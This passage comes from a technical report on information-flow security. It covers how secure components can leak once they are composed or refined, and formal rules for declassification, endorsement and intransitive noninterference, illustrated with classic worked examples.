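In both cases, everything before the change stays the same, and only events in the neutral group may be adjusted after it. If High's presses are confidential, the button machine satisfies deletion but not insertion, because Low can sometimes tell that High did not press but can never tell that High did. If Low sees 1, Low knows that High did not press before Low looked. Deletion also rules out the XOR machine, because after y = 0 Low cannot see a 1 unless High enters a 1.

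Mantel's *Unwinding Possibilistic Security Properties* gives step-by-step proof conditions for a large class of these properties, so a new combination of them does not need its own proof method.

Mantel and Sabelfeld think that no single property is best for every application. The usual choice makes high inputs confidential and puts high outputs in the neutral group, but they recommend this only for systems that do not create new secrets. McLean's key generator creates new secrets, so its keys should be confidential, and deletion then forbids the low channel that repeats them. The journal's entries are also high outputs, but a designer can leave them in the neutral group because they record only what Low already knows.

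## Connecting secure components

Engineers seldom verify a large system as a whole. They prove properties of some parts, buy others from vendors who may not reveal how they work, and connect them all. This is safe for many requirements. For example, if neither of two components ever deletes a file, the combined system never deletes one either, because every run of it consists of a run of each component.

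The properties in the last section, by contrast, require a system to have enough traces that Low cannot rule out other things High might have done. Connecting two components removes traces, because each must now receive exactly what the other sends. McCullough, who introduced generalized noninterference, found that two components can each satisfy it and still leak when connected.

### Two counters

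*Romulus, A Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996), a report that McCullough co-wrote, describes two components, A and B. Each counts the high events it receives and sends, and may send a high message at any time. At some point A outputs a low signal, "stop", and then reports whether its count up to that signal was odd or even. B does the same, except that it receives "stop" as an input.

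The report uses the example against nondeducibility, but each component also satisfies generalized noninterference. If A reports "even" and we insert one more high input before "stop", the count becomes odd. But A could also have sent one more high message just after the new input, which makes the count even again. Low doesn't see high messages, and generalized noninterference lets high outputs change. The same argument works for deleting an input, and for B.

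Now wire them together, so that A's "stop" and all its high messages go to B, and all B's high messages go to A. High users outside can still send inputs to either component. Here is one run:

| Event | A's count | B's count |
|---|---|---|
| A receives a high input from outside | 1 | 0 |
| A sends B a high message | 2 | 1 |
| B sends A a high message | 3 | 2 |
| A sends B a high message | 4 | 3 |
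| A sends "stop" to B | 4 | 3 |
| Both report | "even" | "odd" |

Both components count every message between them. If they exchange *m* messages while A receives *a* inputs from outside and B receives *b*, A's count is *a* + *m* and B's is *b* + *m*. The reports differ exactly when *a* + *b* is odd. In that case, Low sees one "even" and one "odd" and can be certain that High did something.

If we try to hide the outside input by deleting it from the run, A's count falls to 3, but A must still report "even". In A's proof of security, the fix is to add a high message from A. But that message goes to B and raises B's count to 4, and B must still report "odd". In B's proof, the fix is to add a message from B, which raises A's count again. Each fix adds one to both counts, so the counts stay equal and A and B can never give different reports.

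This leaks only one bit, but Brackin and colleagues warn that a designer could combine several slightly leaky systems into a very leaky one. The leak depends on messages arriving the instant A or B sends them. If a message could still be in transit at "stop", one component might have counted it and the other not, so differing reports would no longer prove that High had acted.

### A message that cannot leave

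*A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets Closed Under Selective Interleaving* (McLean, 1994) uses another of McCullough's examples to examine whether the counters were leaking slightly all along and the wiring only made the leak worse.

Each component in this example receives high messages and passes each one on. When a low "cancel" signal arrives, a component that has passed on everything may report "nothing to cancel" or stay silent. Each component satisfies generalized noninterference, since it could always have passed on an extra message in time. But if the components pass their high messages only to each other, a message from outside circulates forever. One of them is always holding it, so they can never both report "nothing to cancel", and if Low sees both reports, it can infer that High has sent nothing.

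Suppose a component with nothing to cancel reports it half the time, and a circulating message is equally likely to be in either component when the signal arrives. The chances are then:

| Low sees | High sends nothing | High sends a message |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 25% | 50% |
| A report from the first only | 25% | 25% |
| A report from the second only | 25% | 25% |
| Both reports | 25% | 0% |

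High can use this difference to send Low about a sixth of a bit each time. Yet each component alone may leak nothing, even by a probabilistic measure. A component that passes messages on faster than High can produce them never has anything to cancel, and it reports this half the time whatever High does. Connecting components can therefore create a leak that neither had alone.

### Product, cascade and feedback

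McLean distinguishes three ways of combining two systems. In a product, they run side by side and exchange nothing. In a cascade, the first system's outputs become the second's inputs, and the second sends nothing back. With feedback, the second system also sends outputs to the first. McLean shows that product and feedback are enough to build any connection between two systems, if the designer can add components that only pass messages through to the outside.

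The table shows whether two systems that satisfy a property always satisfy it when combined. It follows McLean's results except for one entry, which reflects a later correction.

| Property of both systems | Product | Cascade | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separability | yes | yes | yes |
| Noninference | yes | yes | yes |
| Generalized noninterference | yes | yes | no |
| Generalized noninference | yes | no (McLean first said yes) | no |

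A combination marked "no" may still be secure, depending on what the systems do. For example, McLean connects two copies of a system that echoes low inputs and answers high inputs with random high outputs. The combined system satisfies generalized noninterference despite the feedback.

Feedback preserves separability and noninference because these properties leave no choice about which messages pass between the components. With separability, both components can recombine events from the same two runs, so what one sends still matches what the other receives. With noninference, the high messages are removed from both what one component sends and what the other receives.

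Generalized noninterference allows a system's high outputs to change when its high inputs do. In a cascade, this doesn't compromise security. Changing High's inputs to the first system may change the high messages it passes to the second, but the second system has been proven secure against any change to its high inputs. The second system compensates by changing its own high outputs, which leave the combined system and affect nothing else.

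Generalized noninference requires only that the same low events be possible without high inputs, and it can fail even in a cascade of two components that each satisfy it. In the button machine from the last section, Low's first look always shows a 0 if somebody has pressed the button, and otherwise shows 0 or 1. The machine satisfies the property because it can show either value when nobody has pressed the button. Suppose a component in front of it passes on Low's requests to look, and presses the button just before the first request unless High has told it not to. This component also satisfies the property, since without High's instruction Low's requests still go through and only a high output changes. In the cascade, however, Low can see a 1 only if High gave the instruction, because the front component always presses the button when High is silent.

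Zakinthinos and Lee attribute McLean's mistake to an unstated assumption about which traces his functions apply to. They credit McLean with correcting it in *A general theory of composition for a class of “possibilistic” properties* (1996).

McCullough had conjectured that connecting components without feedback always preserves noninterference. Zakinthinos and Lee proved this in *The composability of non-interference* (1995) and gave a method of connecting components that preserves the property even with feedback. Their *How and why feedback composition fails* (1996) covers whole systems built from components that satisfy generalized noninterference. Only feedback between two components can make such a system violate the property. They also proved necessary and sufficient conditions for the whole system to satisfy it, and derived a procedure that designers can follow.

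### Stopping the chain of repairs

If loops are unavoidable, the other option is to require more of each component, as McCullough's restrictiveness does. Restrictiveness was attractive because any collection of restrictive systems, hooked together, forms a restrictive system. *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (McCullough, 1990) presents this result.

Brackin and colleagues use a version with separate rules for inputs and outputs, and they also require a system to accept every input at any time:

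- **Inputs:** states that look the same to Low still look the same after receiving input sequences with the same low events.
- **Outputs:** if one of two such states can produce a sequence of outputs, the other can produce one with the same low events and end in a state that looks the same.

The first rule requires that a high input immediately followed by a low input have the same effect on what Low can see as the low input alone. The counter B breaks this rule because a high input just before "stop" changes what B will report. Component A behaves identically except that its "stop" is an output, so A can always send another high message first to correct its count. A is therefore restrictive. In B, "stop" is an input that can arrive at any time, and the count is final once it arrives.

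The proof of the hook-up theorem considers pairs of states, one from each component. Two pairs look the same to Low if both their halves do. Suppose A produces an output in one pair, and take a second pair that looks the same to Low. By the output rule, from its state in the second pair, A can also produce outputs with the same low events, though the high messages among them may differ. Some of these messages go to B. By the input rule, high messages don't change how B's state looks to Low, so B ends up in a matching state without having to change anything it sends, and no further adjustments are needed.

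The two counters become safe if B keeps counting until it reports, instead of stopping at "stop". B is then restrictive, because it can still send a high message after "stop" to correct its count. Low may again see "even" from A and "odd" from B, but this no longer reveals anything, because the two may have exchanged two messages before "stop" and B may have sent a third afterwards that A did not count.

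Restrictiveness excludes some systems that reveal nothing about High's inputs, such as the late coin toss from the last section. Brackin and colleagues say that its requirement that systems accept every input is a technical simplification, and that systems that refuse some inputs may also be secure. They also found restrictiveness awkward for components that share memory. The simplest approach adds a process to manage the shared memory, but then somebody must show that this process is secure and always replies. They therefore developed a version for shared state, with its own hook-up theorem.

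Johnson and Thayer's forward correctability (1988) achieves much the same with traces instead of states. *On the Composition of Secure Systems* (Mantel, 2002) restates it as generalized noninterference with one added requirement. If someone inserts or deletes a high input immediately before a low input, the high outputs may change only after that low input. The original B fails this requirement because it would have to send its extra message before "stop".

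Mantel found that forward correctability is stronger than composition requires. His weakened forward correctability no longer requires the changes that compensate for a deleted high input to come after the low input. For an inserted high input, it allows changes before the low input if they affect only internal events, which no other component shares. For example, a system might accept a certain low input only after some high event has occurred. If that event was a high input and it is deleted, a high output must replace it before the low input. Forward correctability forbids this, but the weaker property allows it. Mantel proved that the weaker property is still preserved however components are connected, contrary to an earlier published claim that forward correctability was the weakest property of its kind.

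Zakinthinos and Lee proved that the perfect security property is also preserved however components are connected. When a high event is inserted into a trace, the property allows no new high events after it to repair the trace, so no repairs can pass from one component to another.

### The zipping lemma

By 2002 there were many such results, proved with different techniques. Mantel derived most of them from one lemma, a generalization of the one Johnson and Thayer had used for forward correctability. In this lemma, the traces of two components are like the two sides of a zipper, and the closed part is a run on which they already agree. The lemma gives conditions under which one can always merge the remaining events into a single trace of the whole system without changing what Low sees.

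One condition is that no high event may be open to alteration by both components. This usually holds for messages, since the sender may alter its high outputs but the receiver must treat them as inputs. The remaining conditions depend on whether repairs to one component's trace can affect the other:

| Repairs affect the other component | Further demand | Known results explained |
|---|---|---|
| Never | None from the lemma | All these properties under product; separability, noninference and the perfect security property under any wiring |
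| In one direction | The affected component must allow anyone to insert high inputs | Generalized noninterference in a cascade |
| In both directions | Both must allow this, and an insertion just before a low input must not require a new message before it | Forward correctability under any wiring |

The lemma thus groups the results by what happens to the repairs. The seemingly unrelated results for noninference with feedback and generalized noninference in a product both hold because no repair reaches the other component.

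The lemma also covers some larger systems with loops. Mantel considers systems with any number of components, each of which satisfies deletion and insertion, the two requirements behind generalized noninterference. If repairs can pass in at most one direction between any two components, the whole system also satisfies both requirements. Three components can therefore form a ring in which the first sends high messages to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The lemma does not cover the two counters, because each sends high messages directly to the other.

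Some components in such a system don't need a proof. Brackin and colleagues consider an untrusted program that runs at a single level and obeys Bell and LaPadula's rules in the messages it receives and sends. Such a program is automatically restrictive if everything it stores counts as being at its own level, so the hook-up theorem applies without anyone inspecting its code. A Trojan horse under these rules cannot harm secrecy, as long as every component that handles several levels is restrictive. Mantel reaches a similar conclusion for programs that handle only high events or only low ones. He recommends having as few components as possible that handle both, because someone has to verify each one.

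## Refinement can destroy security

Connecting two secure components can create a leak because the connection removes some of their possible runs. Turning a specification into a working program also removes possible runs, so it can create a leak even in a single component.

Engineers often build critical systems by starting with an abstract specification that leaves many choices open, then settling some of those choices at each step until a computer can execute the result. One description refines another if it allows only behaviours that the other also allows. Ryan explains that engineers hope modest steps will keep each proof manageable.

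For ordinary safety requirements, a proof about the specification also applies to every refinement. Suppose no run of the specification writes to the network after reading a file. Refinement only removes behaviours, so every run of the implementation is also a run of the specification, and the implementation never does this either. The argument doesn't cover updates that add behaviours, as retraining a learned model can.

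### A correct implementation that leaks

Suppose a specification lets a program output either 0 or 1, whatever the value of a secret bit. The specification is secure in the possibilistic sense because both outputs are possible for either value of the secret. The table shows the specification's four possible runs and two implementations that each keep only some of them.

| Run | Secret | Output | Specification | "Always output 0" | "Output the secret" |
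|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | possible | possible | possible |
| B | 0 | 1 | possible | removed | removed |
| C | 1 | 0 | possible | possible | removed |
| D | 1 | 1 | possible | removed | possible |

Both implementations are legal refinements. The first is secure, but the second publishes the secret every time.

Researchers call this the refinement paradox and usually credit Jeremy Jacob. *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers* (van der Meyden and Zhang, 2013) cites his 1988 paper along with McLean's 1994 work, and *Preserving Information Flow Properties under Refinement* (Mantel, 2001) calls Jacob's 1989 paper the common reference. But Jacob was probably not the first to see the problem, since McLean credits McCullough with noting in 1987 that many confidentiality properties do not survive refinement.

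By Mantel's account, Jacob showed that removing behaviours can make a system less secure or more secure. For example, a program that may output either 0 or the secret bit leaks, because an output of 1 reveals that the secret is 1. Its refinement that always outputs 0 is secure. Jacob also showed that a change that protects one party's secrets can expose another's, so developers cannot consider each party separately.

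McIver and Morgan object to the word "paradox" because refinement preserves only the properties that its definition covers. Traditional refinement does not preserve a program's speed either.

### Properties of sets of runs

As McLean observed, possibilistic security properties are requirements on sets of runs, not on single runs. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) call any requirement on a system's set of runs a hyperproperty and explain which hyperproperties survive refinement. They use the term "trace property" for an ordinary requirement, which a system satisfies if every one of its runs does.

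Some hyperproperties don't concern secrets. Suppose a service must respond within one second on average over all its runs. If it has two possible runs, with average response times of 0.5 and 1.3 seconds and equally many requests, the overall average is 0.9 seconds. An implementation that keeps only the slower run averages 1.3 seconds and fails the requirement, even though the original service allowed that run.

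Generalized noninterference requires that, for any two runs, there is a third with the high inputs of the first and the low events of the second. In the example, the secret counts as a high input, so a system with runs A and D must also have run B, which combines the secret from A with the output from D. The implementation that outputs the secret keeps A and D but removes B, so it violates the property.

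Other requirements are met as long as every pair of runs agrees in a particular way. Refinement preserves these requirements, because any two runs of the refined system were also runs of the original and so already agreed. In general, refinement preserves exactly those hyperproperties that are closed under subsets, meaning that every subset of an acceptable set of runs is also acceptable.

The difference also affects testing. If two runs that should agree differ, they prove a violation. For possibilistic properties, Clarkson and Schneider proved that no finite collection of partial runs can do this, because some secure system could have produced them all. A tester who never sees a run the property requires cannot tell whether it is impossible or just hasn't happened yet.

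### Schedulers and compilers

Nobody has to rewrite a program by hand for refinement to cause a leak. A scheduler refines a program with several threads by choosing an order for them. Take the two threads from the earlier discussion of timing:

```
if secret = 1 then (eight extra steps); public := 1
public := 0
```

If the threads can run in any order, `public` can end at 0 or 1 for either secret. But suppose the scheduler lets the first thread run for up to five steps, then runs the second, and then returns to the first if it hasn't finished. The final value of `public` then always equals the secret. If the secret is 0, the first thread finishes in two steps, and the second then sets `public` to 0. If the secret is 1, the second thread runs before the first has finished, and the first then sets `public` to 1.

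Van der Meyden and Zhang compared several versions of nondeducibility on inputs, nondeducibility on strategies and restrictiveness under schedulers whose decisions do not depend on what High does. Among the versions of nondeducibility, only those that require security even if Low learns the schedule still hold after every refinement of such a scheduler. For many of the definitions, proving security under one particular scheduler also proves it under all the others. These results do not cover choices that the machine itself makes.

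Compilers also make choices that a programming language leaves open. In C, a compiler may put unused padding bytes between the fields of a data structure. The language does not generally specify what these bytes contain, so the compiled program may often leave old data there. If the program later sends the whole structure over a network, the padding may include part of a password that was previously stored in the same memory.

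### Making Low's view deterministic

One way to avoid the problem is to leave no choice that Low can observe. Observational determinism, as Zdancewic and Myers define it, requires that any two runs that start out looking the same to Low continue to look the same. Clarkson and Schneider write it as

`for all runs t and t′: t[0] =L t′[0] ⇒ t ≈L t′`

Here `t[0]` is the first state of run t, `=L` means that two states look the same to Low, and `≈L` means that two whole runs do. Zdancewic and Myers's version ignores repeated states and allows one run to stop early, so it permits leaks through termination.

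The 0-or-1 specification fails this test because runs A and B start alike for Low but give different outputs. A developer must therefore fix the specification before relying on it. The version that always outputs 0 passes, as does every refinement of it. Roscoe proposed security definitions based on determinism in 1995. Van der Meyden and Zhang note that refinement in CSP, a notation for communicating processes, also preserves these definitions, and that an existing automatic checker can verify them. The seL4 team took a similar approach by making the kernel's specification more deterministic.

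Observational determinism is also easier to prove, because an ordinary safety checker can verify it. Earlier work joined a program to a copy of itself with every variable renamed. For a deterministic program that always finishes, the tool then checks that if the low variables match their copies at the start, they also match at the end, whatever the secrets are. Clarkson and Schneider extended this method to any requirement that a fixed number of finite runs can refute, using that number of copies.

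However, observational determinism forbids harmless randomness. A program that publicly rolls a die violates it even if the program contains no secrets. So does a program that encrypts a message with random bits and shows Low the result. Clarkson and Schneider also see good reasons to let a scheduler vary its order if secrets cannot influence that order, and to leave choices open in a model when their probabilities are unknown.

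### Allowing only some refinements

Mantel keeps the possibilistic properties and changes the refinement step instead. His example has two low events, a and b, and a high event, h. The events can happen in any order, each at most once. A designer decides that b may happen only after a or h. This is an ordinary refinement, but if Low sees b first, Low knows h has happened.

The leak arises because the new rule treats two situations differently although they look the same to Low. Mantel's two operators use the grouping of states from an unwinding proof to prevent this. If the designer asks to disable a low event in one state, the first operator also disables it in every state that looks the same to Low. The second disables it only if the designer asked to disable it in all of those states.

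| What has happened | What Low has seen | b under the designer's rule | b under the first operator | b under the second operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| h | Nothing | allowed | forbidden | allowed |
| a | a | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| a and h | a | allowed | allowed | allowed |

Both results satisfy Zakinthinos and Lee's perfect security property, but neither is exactly what the designer asked for. Mantel proved that, under certain conditions, the first operator removes no more than necessary and the second removes as much as possible. These guarantees require the finest grouping of states that works in the unwinding proof, and after one refinement the grouping may no longer be the finest.

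Mantel's method requires an unwinding proof before the first protected step. Jacob's alternative was to finish the design first and then remove its insecure behaviours. Mantel warns that this might leave so little of the design that the whole development effort would be wasted.

Morgan's *The Shadow Knows* proposed ignorance-preserving refinement, under which an implementation may reveal no more than its specification. *How to brew-up a refinement ordering* (Morgan, 2009) develops the definition for programs with a visible variable v and a hidden variable h. At the end of a run, the attacker can narrow h down to a set of possible values, which Morgan calls the shadow of h. For every outcome of the implementation, the specification must have an outcome with the same v and h and a shadow that is no larger, so the attacker's uncertainty can grow during development but cannot shrink.

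Suppose a program secretly sets h to 0 or 1 and then sets v to 0 or 1 independently of h. The shadow is always {0, 1}. If an implementation instead copies h into v, the shadow after a run with h = 0 is {0}. The specification has no outcome with a shadow that small, so the implementation is not a valid refinement.

The price is a very powerful attacker. Morgan shows why with a program like this, whose last step lets the implementer choose either value:

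`v := h; v := 0; v := 0 or 1`

The last step makes the middle one redundant, so a programmer may delete the middle step. The programmer may then implement the last step by leaving v unchanged, since v already holds 0 or 1. This leaves `v := h`, which reveals the secret. Morgan wants to keep allowing such routine changes, so the original program must already count as revealing h.

We must therefore assume that the attacker remembers every earlier value of v. By a similar argument, we must also assume that the attacker sees which branch a program takes, even if both branches do nothing. Morgan's definition thus rejects `low := high; low := 0` as insecure, although the type systems' definition of noninterference accepts it.

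### Choices that must stay random

Whether refinement is a problem depends on why the specification leaves a choice open. Van der Meyden and Zhang distinguish choices the designer has not made yet from randomness that belongs to the system, such as randomness used to hide information. Developers will eventually make the design choices, so the specification must be secure whatever they choose, but they should preserve the system's randomness.

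Encryption shows how refinement can destroy security. Suppose a program XORs a secret bit with a random key bit and publishes the result. If the specification is only a set of possible runs, the key may be 0 or 1, so an implementation that always uses 0 counts as a refinement, even though it publishes the secret unchanged.

To prevent this, a specification has to mark which choices are free and which must stay random, and a plain set of runs does not. Morgan's definition partly solves the problem. Under it, always setting h to 0 does not refine a secret choice between 0 and 1, because that shrinks the shadow from two values to one. The implementer may still settle a visible choice made independently of h. However, the shadow, like the possibilistic properties, ignores how likely each value is, so a proof of secrecy must also specify the probabilities.

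### Refining the architecture

Development also adds detail, which McLean notes can introduce channels that the original model did not contain. This danger is separate from the removal of runs. In *Modelling Downgrading in Information Flow Security*, Bossi, Piazza and Rossi call the removal of choices "horizontal refinement" and the replacement of an abstract action with a process that carries it out "vertical refinement". They give conditions under which each preserves their security properties.

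One way to add detail safely is to split components into smaller ones. Van der Meyden (2012), in *Architectural Refinement and Notions of Intransitive Noninterference*, describes an architecture as a set of domains with a flow policy. A more detailed architecture refines it if one can assign each new domain to an old one so that:

- every old domain has at least one part;
- if one part may send information to another, the old policy allows the same flow between the domains they belong to.

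For example, a designer may split High into two users and a database, and Low into two users. The database must not send anything directly to a Low user if the original policy did not let High send information to Low.

Van der Meyden proved, for five definitions of security, that any system that complies with the detailed policy also complies with the original one. For the purge-based definition, suppose two sequences of actions are the same after purging for a domain in the original policy. Purging for one of the domain's parts deletes at least as much, because the detailed policy allows flow into the part only where the original policy allows flow into the domain. The two sequences are therefore still the same after the stricter purge, so the part's observations are the same after both. Since this holds for every part, it holds for the whole domain.

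The theorem lets engineers divide a system into components before writing any code, but it applies only to deterministic machines. It does not guarantee that a nondeterministic specification stays secure when engineers settle its open choices.

Even showing a component less information can make a system insecure. Van der Meyden found that such a change preserves security under three of his five definitions but not always under the other two, which limit what a component may pass on based on what it has observed. Suppose an official is allowed to release secret documents after reading them. If a redesign stops the official from opening attachments but still lets them forward the files, they can release information they have never seen.

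## Declassification and endorsement

Releasing secret documents violates noninterference, even when that is the official's job, because what the public learns depends on secrets. Many useful programs also violate it, such as those that publish a hospital's average recovery times or show a cash machine customer whether the PIN was right.

The cash machine's check could be a single line, in which `pin` is secret and the other variables are public:

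`ok := (guess = pin)`

If the guess is 1234, `ok` ends up true when the PIN is 1234 and false when it is 5678, so the program violates noninterference. But a wrong guess rules out only one of 10,000 candidates. If all PINs are equally likely and the machine keeps the card after three wrong guesses, a thief has a 3 in 10,000 chance of finding the PIN. If the machine allows unlimited guesses, the thief can try every number and will find it. Both machines violate noninterference, as does one that shows the PIN on its screen, so noninterference doesn't distinguish between them.

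Designers need exceptions to the flow policy. Declassification deliberately lowers the secrecy of data, and endorsement deliberately raises the trust placed in it. A program might declassify the result of a PIN check or endorse a message after verifying its digital signature.

Sabelfeld and Sands, in *Declassification*, sort the many proposed rules for exceptions to noninterference by what information is released, who releases it, where in the system, and when. A rule that specifies only one of these can leave a gap. In their example, a policy lets a shop record four digits of a customer's card number at each purchase but does not specify who picks the digits. An attacker who requests different digits each time learns all 16 after four purchases.

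### What is released

In the 1970s, Cohen described partial release by sorting the possible secrets into groups. A program's publicly observable behavior must be the same for any two secrets in the same group. For example, if the program may reveal only whether a number is even, the even numbers form one group and the odd numbers another. Noninterference is the case in which all secrets are in one group.

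Sabelfeld and Myers, in *A Model for Delimited Information Release*, let programmers define the groups in the program itself. The expression `declassify(e, low)` computes e and labels the result low. They call each such e an escape hatch. A program satisfies delimited release if, for any two starting memories M₁ and M₂,

`M₁ and M₂ agree on all low variables and all escape hatches ⇒ their runs end with the same low variables`

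As in Volpano and colleagues' theorem, this applies only if both runs finish. Suppose a company with two employees wants to publish their average salary and nothing else:

`avg := declassify((h1 + h2)/2, low)`

This satisfies delimited release. An attacker now adds a line in front that overwrites every salary with the first employee's:

```
h2 := h1
avg := declassify((h1 + h2)/2, low)
```

| | First memory | Second memory |
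|---|---|---|
| Salary h1 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Salary h2 | 60,000 | 40,000 |
| Escape hatch at the start | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Original program publishes | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| Attacker's program publishes | 40,000 | 60,000 |

The escape hatch has the same value in both memories at the start, but the attacker's program publishes different numbers, so it violates delimited release. A checker that only looked for the approved `declassify` line would miss the violation. Sabelfeld and Myers call this a laundering attack, because the program uses permission to release one secret to release a different one.

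Laundering is worse in a loop. An electronic wallet holds a secret amount h, and a shop may find out whether h is at least the price k. An attacker can set the price to 8, 4, 2 and 1 in turn, subtracting it from the wallet whenever there is enough money. If the wallet holds 11:

| Price k | In the wallet | Enough? | Attacker's running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11 | yes | 8 |
| 4 | 3 | no | 8 |
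| 2 | 3 | yes | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 11 |

Each answer halves the number of candidates, so 14 answers are enough to identify any of 10,000 amounts. Delimited release rejects the loop because the escape hatch covers the comparison only for the starting values of h and k.

Sabelfeld and Myers enforce their definition with a type system that forbids changing a variable before declassifying an expression that uses it. The type system rejects both attacks, but also some secure programs, such as one that replaces a number with its parity and then declassifies the parity. Lux and Mantel (2009) warn that other rules about what a program may release are written much like delimited release but differ significantly in meaning.

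The one-line PIN check satisfies delimited release if the programmer declassifies the comparison, but a program that loops through all the guesses does not. The definition applies to one run at a time, so a thief can run the one-line check 10,000 times without violating it. The designer has to limit the number of attempts separately.

Delimited release also ignores how hard it is to work backwards from what was released. If f is any reversible function, the following program passes:

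`l := declassify(f(h), low); l := h`

Because f(h) determines h, the definition treats releasing either as releasing both. If f is encryption with a fixed key, a programmer who meant to allow the release of only the encrypted message has also allowed the release of the message itself. Li and Zdancewic's relaxed noninterference avoids some of this problem by restricting the form of the computation as well as its result. It can therefore distinguish testing a secret against guesses from publishing it, although unlimited tests would eventually reveal the secret.

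### Who controls the release

The simplest rule for who may declassify data is that its owner may, as in Jif. For data with several owners, *Decentralized Delimited Release* describes a monitor that enforces all their policies and prevents laundering, but also blocks some secure runs.

But an attacker can influence a release without performing it. Myers, Sabelfeld and Zdancewic, in *Enforcing Robust Declassification and Qualified Robustness*, consider a program like this:

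`if x then y := declassify(z, low)`

If a program releases the value of a variable z depending on the value of x, an attacker could control whether the release happens by setting x, or change what the program releases by getting another secret copied into z. Robust declassification prevents both, so an attacker who interferes with the system learns no more than one who only observes it. Reviewers then need to check only what the system releases when nobody attacks it.

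Myers and colleagues define this precisely by leaving holes in the trusted program for the attacker's code. That code may use only public, untrusted variables, and it may not declassify anything. For any two starting memories, if both runs finish and look the same to the attacker under one attack, they must also look the same under any other attack for which both finish. A type system enforces this by allowing declassification only of trusted data, and only at points in the program that untrusted data has not influenced.

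Robustness does not limit what a program releases. A program that publishes every salary is robust if no attacker had any influence on the decision to publish. The PIN check is not robust, because anyone who enters a guess, customer or attacker, necessarily chooses which fact about the PIN to learn. If an attacker guesses 1111, the check refuses whether the PIN is 1234 or 5678, but a guess of 1234 distinguishes the two.

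The program has to endorse the guess before it can use it in the check. Myers and colleagues call the resulting weaker guarantee qualified robustness because it gives untrusted people limited influence over what the program releases.

Endorsement also needs its own rule. Suppose Alice and Bob submit sealed bids in an auction. Bob cannot read Alice's bid, but a poorly written program lets him submit "Alice's bid plus one dollar". The auctioneer's program endorses his bid and later declassifies both bids. Both count as trusted by then, so the declassification appears safe, but Bob wins without having known Alice's bid.

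Cecchetti, Myers and Arden ruled this out in *Nonmalleable Information Flow Control* (2017). They combine robust declassification with its counterpart, transparent endorsement, which lets a program endorse data only if whoever supplied it could have read it. The name comes from cryptography, where an encryption scheme is malleable if someone can turn one encrypted message into a related one without reading it. With only the four labels from the start of this report, the two rules together prevent a program from declassifying or endorsing data that is both secret and untrusted, such as a summary that draws on both a customer's account and a stranger's web page. Systems that relabel data for language-model agents also have to handle such data.

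Sabelfeld and Sands suggested a condition called robust endorsement, under which untrusted data may not influence the decision to endorse. They argued that declassification and endorsement are both dangerous privileges, so it might make sense to put similar restrictions on both rather than mirror-image ones.

### Where information may pass

Another way to control release is to route all released information through one place. Rushby calls this channel control and illustrates it with a device that encrypts messages before they go onto a network. Plaintext arrives on the device's Red side. The body of each message goes through an encryption unit, Crypto. The header, which the network's switches must be able to read, goes through a Bypass. The Black side reassembles the message and sends it out. Information may flow from Red to Black only through Crypto or the Bypass.

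This policy is intransitive, and the original definition of noninterference cannot express it. If the policy forbids Red from interfering with Black, purging for Black deletes all of Red's actions, including those that sent messages through Crypto, so a device that works properly counts as insecure. If the policy allows Red to interfere with Black, it also allows Red to send plaintext straight to the network.

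Haigh and Young solved this in 1987 by purging fewer actions, and Rushby made their definition precise. Their purge keeps an action if later actions could have carried its effects to the observer along permitted channels. It goes through the actions from last to first, starting with a list that contains only the observer. If an action's domain may interfere with any domain on the list, the purge keeps the action and adds its domain to the list. Otherwise, it deletes the action. As before, the system is secure if the observer always gets the same output after the full sequence as after the purged one.

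We can try this on the earlier machine with a high bit and a low bit, both starting at 0. Give the copy action, which sets the low bit to the value of the high bit, to a new domain called Downgrader. High may interfere with Downgrader, and Downgrader with Low, but High may not interfere directly with Low. Suppose High flips its bit, Downgrader copies it, High flips it again, and Low looks:

| Action, from last to first | On the list so far | Result |
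|---|---|---|
| flip-high, second time | Low | deleted |
| copy | Low | kept; Downgrader joins the list |
| flip-high, first time | Low, Downgrader | kept; High joins the list |

Low sees 1 whether or not the second flip takes place, as the definition requires. Low is allowed to learn about the first flip because Downgrader acted after it. The original purge would have deleted both flips, so Low would have seen 0 and the machine would have counted as insecure.

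The unwinding proof needs one change. Output consistency and local respect stay the same, but step consistency becomes weaker:

`s ~[u] t and s ~[dom(a)] t ⇒ step(s, a) ~[u] step(t, a)`

What u sees after an action may now depend on what u saw before and on what the acting domain could see. The copy action broke the old condition in the states (0, 0) and (1, 0), which look the same to Low. It does not break the new condition, because these states look different to Downgrader, which can see the high bit. Local respect still prevents High from changing the low bit directly.

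Haigh and Young kept the old step consistency condition in their unwinding theorem, and Rushby argued that the theorem was either false or of little use. He checked the proof of his own version by computer. For transitive policies, his definition of security is equivalent to the original one.

Van der Meyden (2007), in *A comparison of semantic models for intransitive noninterference*, reports a more basic objection, which is that Haigh and Young's purge permits flows the policy was meant to forbid. Suppose there are two High users, H1 and H2, and each has a separate downgrader, D1 or D2, that receives information only from that user. Compare two sequences of actions:

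- H1, H2, D1, D2
- H2, H1, D1, D2

Suppose two sequences differ only in whether High user H1 or High user H2 acts first. The purge for Low deletes nothing from either sequence, because each user's downgrader acts afterwards. The purged sequences therefore differ, so the definition allows Low to see different outputs. A machine could wait until both downgraders, D1 and D2, had acted and then show Low which user went first. But D1 is allowed to know only what H1 did, and D2 only what H2 did, so neither downgrader could have released the order in which H1 and H2 acted.

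Van der Meyden's repair, TA-security, keeps track of the most that each domain could know. If an action a comes after a sequence α, and a's domain may interfere with u, then

`know(αa, u) = (know(α, u), know(α, dom(a)), a)`

So u keeps what it knew, learns that a happened, and receives everything that a's domain could have known just before a. If a's domain may not interfere with u, u's knowledge does not change. A system is secure if u observes the same thing after any two action sequences that leave u with the same knowledge. In the example, D1 can pass on only that H1 acted, and D2 can pass on only that H2 acted. Low's knowledge is therefore the same after both sequences, so the system must hide the order of H1's and H2's actions from Low.

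TA-security is stricter than Haigh and Young's definition. Stricter still are the two definitions, mentioned earlier, that forbid an official from forwarding unread attachments.

None of these definitions restricts what a downgrader releases. Rushby's policy would still hold if the Bypass forwarded whole messages unencrypted, and he treats specifying the Bypass as a separate problem.

"Where" can also mean a line of code. Mantel and Sands let programmers mark the assignments that may declassify, written here in square brackets, and forbid leaks anywhere else:

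`if h = 0 then [l := h1] else [l := h2]`

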